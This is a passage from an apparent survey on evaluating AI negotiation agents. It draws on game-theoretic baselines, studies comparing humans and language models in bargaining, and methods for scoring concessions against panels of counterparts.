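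*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares people and programs playing the same game. Three players each start with ten chips of each colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone, while each player has a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 for a chip of any other colour. Over nine turns, players propose swaps, such as three red chips for two green ones, and the other two decide whether to accept. First, 216 people played in groups of three. Groups of language models and groups of Bayesian agents then repeated the games.

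The Bayesian agents work like the best-response baseline. They keep a probability for each set of values the others might have, rule out values that conflict with what the others accept or refuse, and propose the swap with the highest expected gain. They assume that the others, like the myopic buyer, accept any swap that leaves them better off. The table shows results for the three-colour version.

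| Group | Share of the possible total gain | Proposer's average gain per accepted swap | Average chips given per chip received |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59% | $1.21 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 62% | $0.44 | 1.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | $0.33 | 1.39 |
| Bayesian agents | 80% | $3.17 | 0.94 |

People and GPT-4o achieved similar total gains but bargained differently. People tended to swap chips one for one, which many of them described as fair. GPT-4o gave away far more chips than it received, and its proposers kept about a third as much per accepted swap as human proposers did. This generosity doesn't show up in the total because one player gains what another gives up. An evaluator therefore has to look at individual gains to judge whether an agent conceded too much.

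The Bayesian agents scored high, but their policy might not be best against people. Members of each group played only with one another, so the Bayesian agents met counterparts who accepted every profitable swap. People who care about equal exchange might refuse some of the same proposals. Qian and colleagues also note that the game has no tractable equilibrium solution, so the results don't show how far any group was from equilibrium play.

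### Can a language model stand in for a person?

An evaluator with no records of human decisions might ask a language model how a person would respond. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tested this approach on 10,050 decisions that people had made in bargaining, price negotiation, persuasion and repeated matrix games. The study compared 120 pairs of open models, each with a base model trained only to predict text and an aligned version trained further to give responses that people approve of.

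The researchers gave each model the rules and the history up to a decision, then recorded the probabilities it assigned to words such as "accept" and "reject". They measured how well these probabilities correlated with people's actual choices. The base model did better than the aligned model in 213 of 235 valid comparisons, including 75 of 79 in bargaining and 25 of 26 in price negotiation. Prompting the models to predict a human's choice did not help the aligned models. With that prompt, base models did better in 105 bargaining and price negotiation comparisons, and aligned models did better in 3.

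The aligned models did better than the base models when there was no history to consider. They won 61 to 32 on first-round bargaining decisions but lost 82 to 4 on later ones. They also won 57 to 14 on one-shot matrix games, where their predictions correlated more strongly with Nash equilibrium than the base models' did (0.41 compared with 0.28). People's choices in those games had a correlation of 0.62 with equilibrium. Shapira and colleagues conclude that alignment shifts a model's predictions away from how people behave and towards how they should.

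What a player "should" do can mean the equilibrium play for a self-interested player or the behaviour that human raters approve of, which is more likely to be fair and cooperative. These meanings conflict in bargaining. In an ultimatum game, for example, the equilibrium offer is almost nothing, while the fair offer is about half. The researchers measured closeness to equilibrium only in the one-shot matrix games, so their results don't show that aligned models expect people to haggle as equilibrium predicts.

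The finding still matters for a best-response baseline, because many concessions come after the first round, where the aligned models predicted worst. Replacing them with base models wouldn't solve the whole problem, because a model's predictions can correlate well with human decisions and still get the acceptance rate wrong. If a model put every acceptance probability at half its true value, the correlation would be the same, but a seller who relied on it would cut her price too far. The people in the bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games were also playing against language models without knowing it, and might have responded differently to human opponents.

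### How long does an estimate last?

The ideal concession can depend heavily on who the counterpart is. Suppose the camera seller has one last quote, and both sides know that her limit is 200 and the buyer's is 260. A program that accepts any gain will pay 259. If the buyer instead behaves like a typical ultimatum responder, she does better to quote between 230 and 236, which leaves him 40% to 50% of the surplus. A quote of 235 is therefore about right for a person who behaves this way, but it concedes 24 more than necessary to the program.

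Language models also differ from one another. Two smaller models that Qian and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, offered to swap exactly one chip for one other in about 90% of their proposals, unlike the larger models. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, in *LLM Rationalis?*, compared four language models with human negotiators. People adapted to the situation, while the models opened at the extremes of the range of possible agreement and aimed for fixed points regardless of who had the stronger position.

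Prompts have less predictable effects. In an experiment by Deng and colleagues, asking for patience instead of haste reduced the seller's share by 15 points. But when Qian and colleagues had GPT-4o draft three proposals and choose the best, the group's total gain barely changed. An evaluator therefore can't tell in advance whether acceptance rates recorded under one prompt will hold under another.

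None of these studies measured how quickly acceptance behaviour drifts, but some evidence suggests it can change within weeks or even a single session. In the shrinking-pie experiment, opening demands changed after one game. On eBay Germany, the effect of allowing messages grew over four weeks. Rule changes can also make records obsolete. In 2017 eBay raised the limit from three offers per party to five, hoping to rescue negotiations that were running out of offers. Only about 1% of negotiations in the earlier records reached the old limit, so those records contain little evidence about how people behave near it.

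A software counterpart can change immediately when a company replaces the model behind its agent or rewrites the prompt. Acceptance rates measured before the change describe the old agent, so an evaluator needs to record the model version and prompt with every estimate and collect new data when either changes.

Some verdicts can hold even if responders' behavior changes considerably. In the ultimatum game, if responders always accept an equal split, offering 20% earns more only when more than 62.5% of responders accept it. Most people reject such offers, so acceptance would have to rise by more than 12 points to reverse the verdict. The comparison between 40% and an equal split is much more sensitive, reversing at an acceptance rate of 83%, about one point below the average in the meta-analysis. Near that point, the two offers earn almost the same, so the proposer loses very little by choosing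 the wrong one.

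## Can one benchmark guard against both errors?

A best-response baseline built on old records can reward a seller for exploiting habits that buyers no longer have. An equilibrium baseline can penalise the seller for using good evidence that a buyer is naive. The simplest way to allow for both possibilities is to score the seller against a mixture of buyers.

### Mixed populations

Suppose a fraction q of the buyers in the two-round game are myopic and the rest are strategic. A seller who asks for 100 and then 50 earns 25 + 45q on average. This beats the 55 from asking for 75 and then 50 only when q exceeds two thirds.

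The figure of 25 assumes that strategic buyers are certain the seller will cut her price. If they all refuse 100, the remaining buyers are the high-value strategic ones, a share of 0.6(1 − q), and the low-value ones, a share of 0.4. When q is above one third, the low-value group is larger, so the seller cuts to 50 and the strategic buyers were right to wait. When q is below one third, she prefers to hold at 100, so in equilibrium some strategic buyers accept 100, and opening at that price earns her 40. That is still less than 55, so the threshold remains two thirds.

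An evaluator with the wrong estimate of q will misjudge the seller. If 80% of buyers are myopic, asking for 100 is correct and earns 61, but an evaluator who thinks 50% are myopic will assign the seller a regret of 7.5.

A seller with no estimate of q can still limit her regret. Opening at 100 and then cutting to 50 costs her 30 if every buyer is strategic and certain of the cut, and opening at 75 costs her 15 if every buyer is myopic. If she randomly opens at 100 a third of the time and at 75 otherwise, her average regret is at most 10, whatever q is. This partly protects her against both errors, but a seller who knew q would almost always do better.

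### The commitment benchmark

A seller who could bind herself to a price of about 100 in both rounds would earn nearly 60 instead of 55. Game theorists call her a Stackelberg leader, a player who commits to a policy that the other player sees before responding (Damer and Gini, 2017, *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*).

She would earn this from myopic and strategic buyers alike. Cutting to 50 after a refusal would bring in more only if 25 + 45q exceeded 60, which requires more than 78% of buyers to be myopic. Promising to cut only some of the time doesn't help her against strategic buyers. If she commits to cutting with probability c, a high-value buyer will pay at most 100 − 25c in round one, so she loses 15c on those buyers and gains only 10c from the low-value ones.

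Commitment makes it harder to score a single price. Once a buyer has refused 99, only low-value buyers remain, and a seller who holds firm earns nothing, while cutting her price would have earned her 50. An evaluator who looks only at that moment will call her stubborn. But if buyers learn that she always cuts, her average earnings fall to 25.

This benchmark suits a company that deploys one agent with a fixed price rule in thousands of negotiations, provided buyers can observe the rule or learn it from experience. Merely saying that a price is final does not commit the agent to it. The benchmark also measures only the seller's interest. Under commitment, low-value buyers never get the item, so the total gain from trade is 60, compared with 70 in equilibrium.

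### Restricted Nash response

Researchers who build poker programs have studied how to exploit an opponent without becoming easy to exploit. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling proposed the restricted Nash response in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (2007). They assume that the opponent follows a given model with probability p and otherwise plays as well as possible, then solve for an equilibrium of this modified game. The result is an ordinary equilibrium strategy when p is 0 and a best response to the model when p is 1.

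The guarantee applies to zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. For every p, there is some ε such that the strategy does at most ε worse than equilibrium play against the worst possible opponent, and no other strategy at least as safe does better against the model.

They tested the method against eight programs in two-player Texas Hold'em. The table shows three strategies' winnings per hand, in thousandths of a small bet. For scale, a player who always folds loses 750.

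| Strategy | Against a weak program, A60 | Average against all eight |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to A60 | 2,170 | −142 |
| Restricted Nash response to A60 | 582 | 78 |
| Approximate equilibrium | 93 | 56 |

The best response to A60 lost to all seven other programs. The restricted response gave up most of the winnings against A60 but did better on average than the equilibrium strategy.

Another pair of opponents is relevant to what happens when a company updates its agent. The two programs used the same method and differed only in how long their designers had run it. The best response to the first program won 75 from the second, about 30% less than the 106 won by the best response to the second. For restricted responses, the difference was only 6.

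### Safe exploitation

Other methods start from a limit on losses. In *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, Jeary and Turrini (2023) describe the aim as exploiting an opponent's mistakes while still expecting at least the value of the game, the amount equilibrium play guarantees. In one method that Damer and Gini summarise, the player begins with an equilibrium strategy. When the opponent's mistakes raise her expected winnings, she can risk up to the amount of that gain to exploit him further.

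The original methods need a known equilibrium, but the equilibria of large games are seldom known. Jeary and Turrini therefore replace the value of the game with the worst-case payoff of the player's approximate strategy. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) builds a cautious model of the opponent from accumulated evidence, solves for a response, and checks how exploitable that response is before using it. The check is exact, but it works only in games small enough to solve completely.

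### What is lost in bargaining

These guarantees depend on a property of two-player zero-sum games that bargaining lacks. In those games, an opponent who departs from equilibrium can't push an equilibrium player below the value of the game. In the two-round bargaining game, the equilibrium seller expects 55, but she earns 25 from a stubborn buyer and nothing from one who refuses every price.

The buyer can always refuse to trade, so every seller policy has a worst-case payoff of zero, and a rule that limits worst-case losses excludes no policy. Damer and Gini point out this problem for any game in which the opponent has a move that punishes the player whatever she does. In such games, the safe method plays a best response to its prediction.

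Zero-sum equilibria are also interchangeable, so a player can choose her part of any equilibrium without knowing which one her opponent has chosen. Bargainers who play parts of different equilibria can lose the deal, as when the camera seller demands 40 of the 60 and the buyer demands 30.

One fix is to assume that the free part of the opponent's behaviour serves his own interests instead of harming the player. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) uses this assumption to extend the restricted Nash response to games that aren't zero-sum and to games with more than two players. If the model is a myopic buyer, the two-round calculation becomes the mixture above, with p in place of q. The seller's opening price jumps from 75 to 100 when p passes two thirds. Damer and Gini found similar jumps in their test game, and note that more confidence in the prediction can even lower a player's payoff against an opponent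 who plays as predicted.

Their alternative assumes that the opponent either follows the prediction or sees the player's policy and responds optimally to it. They maximise the player's expected payoff on that assumption, subject to a limit on her worst-case loss. In the two-round game, the seller would hold at just under 100 until her confidence that the buyer is myopic passed 78%, then switch to cutting. This recommendation is sensible only if buyers can see her policy.

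In repeated negotiations, a player can also respond to exploitation after it happens. DiGiovanni and Tewari (2021), in *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games*, give an algorithm that searches among strategies suited to several classes of opponent. If it detects exploitation, it switches to a policy that enforces a fair outcome. This removes the opponent's incentive to adopt an algorithm that holds the player below that outcome. A supplier's agent could use this approach with a retailer it meets every week, but it wouldn't work for a one-time sale, such as someone selling a camera.

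### Models of imperfect reasoning

Behavioural models assume that people respond to their interests but make mistakes. In quantal response models, players choose better actions more often than worse ones, so serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey developed these models into an equilibrium concept in 1995.

Suppose a high-value buyer who expects a cut to 50 accepts an opening price with probability

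1 / (1 + e^−g)

where g is how much more he gains by accepting than by waiting. At 75, g is 0 and he accepts half the time, so the seller earns only 40. At 71, g is 4, he accepts 98% of the time, and she earns 52. (For simplicity, only high-value buyers make errors here, and only in round one.) The best opening price is close to 71. A seller who asks for slightly less than the exact equilibrium price may therefore be allowing sensibly for human error.

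Level-k models instead limit how many steps ahead people reason. The earlier rounds of advice to sellers and buyers follow this pattern. They start from a naive, myopic buyer and end with a seller who asks for 75 and then 50.

The result depends on the starting point, meaning how the naive buyer is assumed to behave. If the naive buyer is stubborn, the first seller asks for 50 at once. If she opened higher and he refused, she would learn nothing from the refusal and would ask for 100 next. A buyer who foresees this accepts any opening price up to his value, as a myopic buyer does, so the next seller asks for 100. A seller at the same level of reasoning asks for 75 under the first starting point and 100 under this one. An evaluator therefore needs evidence about how naive buyers behave as well as how far people reason.

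Interactive POMDPs, which Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi introduced in 2005, treat these levels as something the negotiator is uncertain about. They extend the partially observable decision process used for the best-response baseline by adding the counterpart's beliefs and way of reasoning to the hidden state. These may include the counterpart's model of the negotiator.

For example, a seller who thinks 80% of buyers are myopic and the rest strategic can update on value and sophistication together. If a buyer refuses 100, she can rule out myopic high-value buyers, who would have accepted. Strategic high-value buyers make up 12% of the original population and low-value buyers 40%, so the chance that this buyer has a high value is 23%, and she should cut the price to 50. The method gives the best policy for her initial beliefs in any kind of game, but it guarantees nothing if those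 beliefs are wrong. The modeller must also limit the depth of nesting, and the amount of calculation grows quickly with each level.

### A share that needs no equilibrium

Alexander Wolitzky found a guarantee made for bargaining. In the model of Wolitzky (2012), in *Reputational Bargaining With Minimal Knowledge of Rationality*, two players announce how they will bargain, and each may then become committed to that announcement. A player knows that the other is rational but needn't know what he expects her to do. If her chance of becoming committed is e, she can guarantee herself the share

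1 / (1 − ln e)

This is 30% if the chance is 1 in 10, and 13% if it is 1 in 1,000. In the camera sale, a seller with a 1 in 10 chance can guarantee 18 of the 60.

To do so, she demands 18 now and raises the demand just enough to compensate for delay. If delay costs 10% a day, she demands about 30 after five days. A deal is then worth the same to her no matter when the buyer accepts. The longer she insists, the more likely she is to be committed, and a rational buyer gives in by the time the demand reaches the whole surplus.

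A seller in this position who averages less than 18 has done worse than she could have guaranteed herself, and an evaluator can conclude this without choosing an equilibrium. But the guarantee is modest compared with the half of the surplus that two equally patient players can each expect in the stubbornness model in *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000).

Wolitzky's supplement shows that the bound still holds if the players make discrete, frequent offers instead of bargaining in continuous time. It also holds under a stricter standard of rationality that repeatedly eliminates bad strategies. But it fails if both changes are made together, because that standard is strong enough to solve ordinary bargaining with discrete offers.

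### Measuring an equilibrium among actual agents

Language models negotiate in ways too complicated to write down as a game and solve, so empirical game-theoretic analysis replaces the full game with a smaller one in which each move is a choice of agent. The evaluator chooses a set of agents, has every pair negotiate many times, and records the average payoffs. The evaluator then finds the smaller game's equilibria, which may be mixtures of agents, and measures how much each agent would lose by playing against them.

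The two-round game illustrates the procedure. The seller can choose among three plans, "100, then 50", "75, then 50" and "50 at once". One buyer is myopic, and the other refuses any price above 75 and waits for 50. If the seller opens at 75, both buyers accept when their value is high, and both gain 15 on average, so neither has a reason to switch to the other's policy. Opening at 75 is therefore part of an equilibrium with any share of myopic buyers up to two thirds.

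The plan "100, then 50" has a regret of 30 if that share is zero and no regret if it is two thirds. Asking for 50 at once has a regret of 5 in all of these equilibria. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) uses software to list the extreme points of the equilibrium set in games among 13 language models. In an example like the one above, regret changes steadily between the extreme points, so the evaluator can find its whole range from them.

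The result also depends on which agents the evaluator includes. If the evaluator leaves out the buyer who waits, "100, then 50" becomes the only equilibrium plan and has no regret.

In 2025, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues applied the method in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* to nine language-model variants, agents trained by reinforcement learning, and simple rule-based agents. The agents divided a set of items that each agent valued differently. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o had the lowest exploitability and the best balance between total value and fairness. A rigid strategy called Tough exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. Testing only language models could have missed those weaknesses, which is a good reason to include crude hard bargainers in any panel. More strategic guidance in the prompts reduced obvious mistakes.

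A table of average payoffs also leaves out what happens after moves that nobody makes in equilibrium. The myopic buyer can be part of an equilibrium in the example because no equilibrium seller opens at 100. If a seller did, accepting would be a mistake, since the seller would cut to 50 after a rejection. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium would rule this buyer out, but only if the evaluator keeps the order of moves in the smaller game.

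Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2026), in *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, provide an algorithm for two-player games that keep this order. It adapts counterfactual regret minimisation, a method from poker in which a program plays itself repeatedly and shifts at each decision towards actions that would have done better. Their version also updates each player's beliefs after every pass. Their proof that it converges to a perfect Bayesian equilibrium covers only zero-sum games. In about 2,000 test games that weren't zero-sum, the largest gain from changing any one decision averaged about 0.01, where payoffs were on the order of 10.

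Konicki and colleagues also used the algorithm to decide which agents to add to a smaller game. The program solves the current game, trains a new best response to the solution, adds it and repeats. In a card game with hidden moves, perfect Bayesian equilibria mostly led to better models than ordinary Nash equilibria did. In a bargaining game where players had private values and outside offers, neither was clearly better. They suggest this bargaining game had too little hidden information for beliefs to matter much.

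To interpret an unexpected move, the algorithm also divides belief equally among the explanations it ranks as most plausible. If it ranked both kinds of buyer equally in the earlier buyer-offer game, the seller would accept an unexpected offer of 35, because refusing would be worth only 25 to her. Under the optimistic conjectures described earlier, she should refuse it. An evaluator who uses such software should report this rule, since it can determine the verdict.

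### Training against one opponent

An evaluator could also, in principle, approximate the best response by training an agent against a fixed counterpart. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models, the 8-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. The models were first trained to imitate negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1, then trained against GPT-4.1 with reinforcement learning. The researchers tested them against GPT-4.1 and against o3-mini, which the models had not trained against.

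The table shows results for the smaller model as a buyer when a deal was possible. The overall share is the deal rate multiplied by the average share of the surplus in completed deals.

| Stage | Share in deals with GPT-4.1 | Overall share against GPT-4.1 | Share in deals with o3-mini | Overall share against o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22% | 12% | 11% | 6% |
| After imitation | 41% | 28% | 36% | 25% |
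| After reinforcement learning | 20% | 14% | 12% | 8% |

Most of the gain from imitation carried over to the unfamiliar opponent. Reinforcement learning then removed most of that gain, even against the opponent the model had practised with. The final agent was therefore far from a best response to GPT-4.1. If an evaluator had used the final agent as the baseline, the version from the previous stage would have had negative regret.

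Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward, which gave a utility score of zero both to walking away from a bad deal and to accepting a price beyond the agent's limit. This encouraged the agent to close deals. Their explanation fits the larger model's results as a seller, where its deal rate against GPT-4.1 fell from 97% to 49% after imitation, then rose to 99%. It doesn't fully explain the smaller model's results as a buyer, where its deal rate stayed at about 70% while its share halved.

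The clearest problem with the unfamiliar opponent, o3-mini, appeared when no deal was worth making. Before training, the smaller model, as a seller, accepted prices below its limit in 4% of these cases against either opponent. After reinforcement learning, the rate stayed at 4% against GPT-4.1, the training opponent, but rose to 6.5% against o3-mini. An evaluator who tested only against GPT-4.1 would have seen no change.

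### A score sheet for one concession

No single number covers all of these possibilities, so an evaluator should report several. One is the agent's payoff against each member of a named panel of opponents, with the model versions and prompts, because an average over the panel would hide differences between opponents. In a tournament among five larger models, Bergemann and colleagues found that o3 as a seller took 88% of the surplus from Gemini 2.5 Flash but 68% from a copy of itself. When no deal was worth making, GPT-4.1 as a seller broke its limit in 2.3% of negotiations overall but in 11.5% of those against o3.

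The panel also needs counterparts of different strengths. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, which covers more than 5,000 games and 30 models, reports that more capable agents create more total value but also extract more from weaker ones. An agent's score can therefore rise because its counterparts are weak, so the evaluator should replace panel members as better models appear.

Exploitability measures how much the agent could lose if counterparts learned its policy. In bargaining, the evaluator should measure it with a counterpart that maximises its own payoff, because one that refuses everything would make all agents look equally bad. The evaluator can train such a counterpart against a frozen copy of the agent, but training may miss the best reply, so the result is only a lower limit on the possible loss. Davis, Burch and Bowling (2014) note in *Using Response Functions to Measure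 Strategy Strength* that exploitability measures the worst case without showing how likely it is. It therefore can't replace the panel results.

The last item is the lowest and highest regret over the equilibria the evaluator can't rule out.

Suppose a seller in the two-round game opens at 100, is refused and cuts to 50. The panel consists of the myopic buyer, the stubborn buyer and one who always refuses prices above 75 in round one. The evaluator estimates that these make up 50%, 20% and 30% of the buyers the seller will meet. All figures in the table are average payoffs in round-one value. The last column shows how much of the regret comes from the cut, given the opening price of 100.

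| Counterpart | Seller earns | Best policy earns | Regret | Regret from the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 70 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Stubborn | 25 | 50 | 25 | 5 |
| Refuses above 75 | 25 | 55 | 30 | 5 |
| Mixture of the three | 47.5 | 50 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Equilibrium buyer | 40 | 55 | 15 | 0 |
| Knows her policy, and she can commit | 25 | 60 | 35 | 35 |

Her exploitability is 30, the difference between the equilibrium payoff of 55 and the 25 she earns from a buyer who knows her plan. The game has only one equilibrium, so her equilibrium regret is a single value, 15, instead of a range.

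The cut was correct against the mixture, although it was a mistake against two of the three panel members. After the buyer refuses 100, the chance that the buyer has a high value is 43%, so asking for 50 earns more than holding. Averaging the three separate regrets would give 14 instead of 2.5, because it would penalize her for not knowing which buyer she faced.

The bottom row reverses the verdict on the cut. If the seller can bind herself to a policy and buyers know it, holding at just under 100 would have earned nearly 60. The evaluator should include that row only if evidence shows that she could have made this commitment and that buyers would have believed it.
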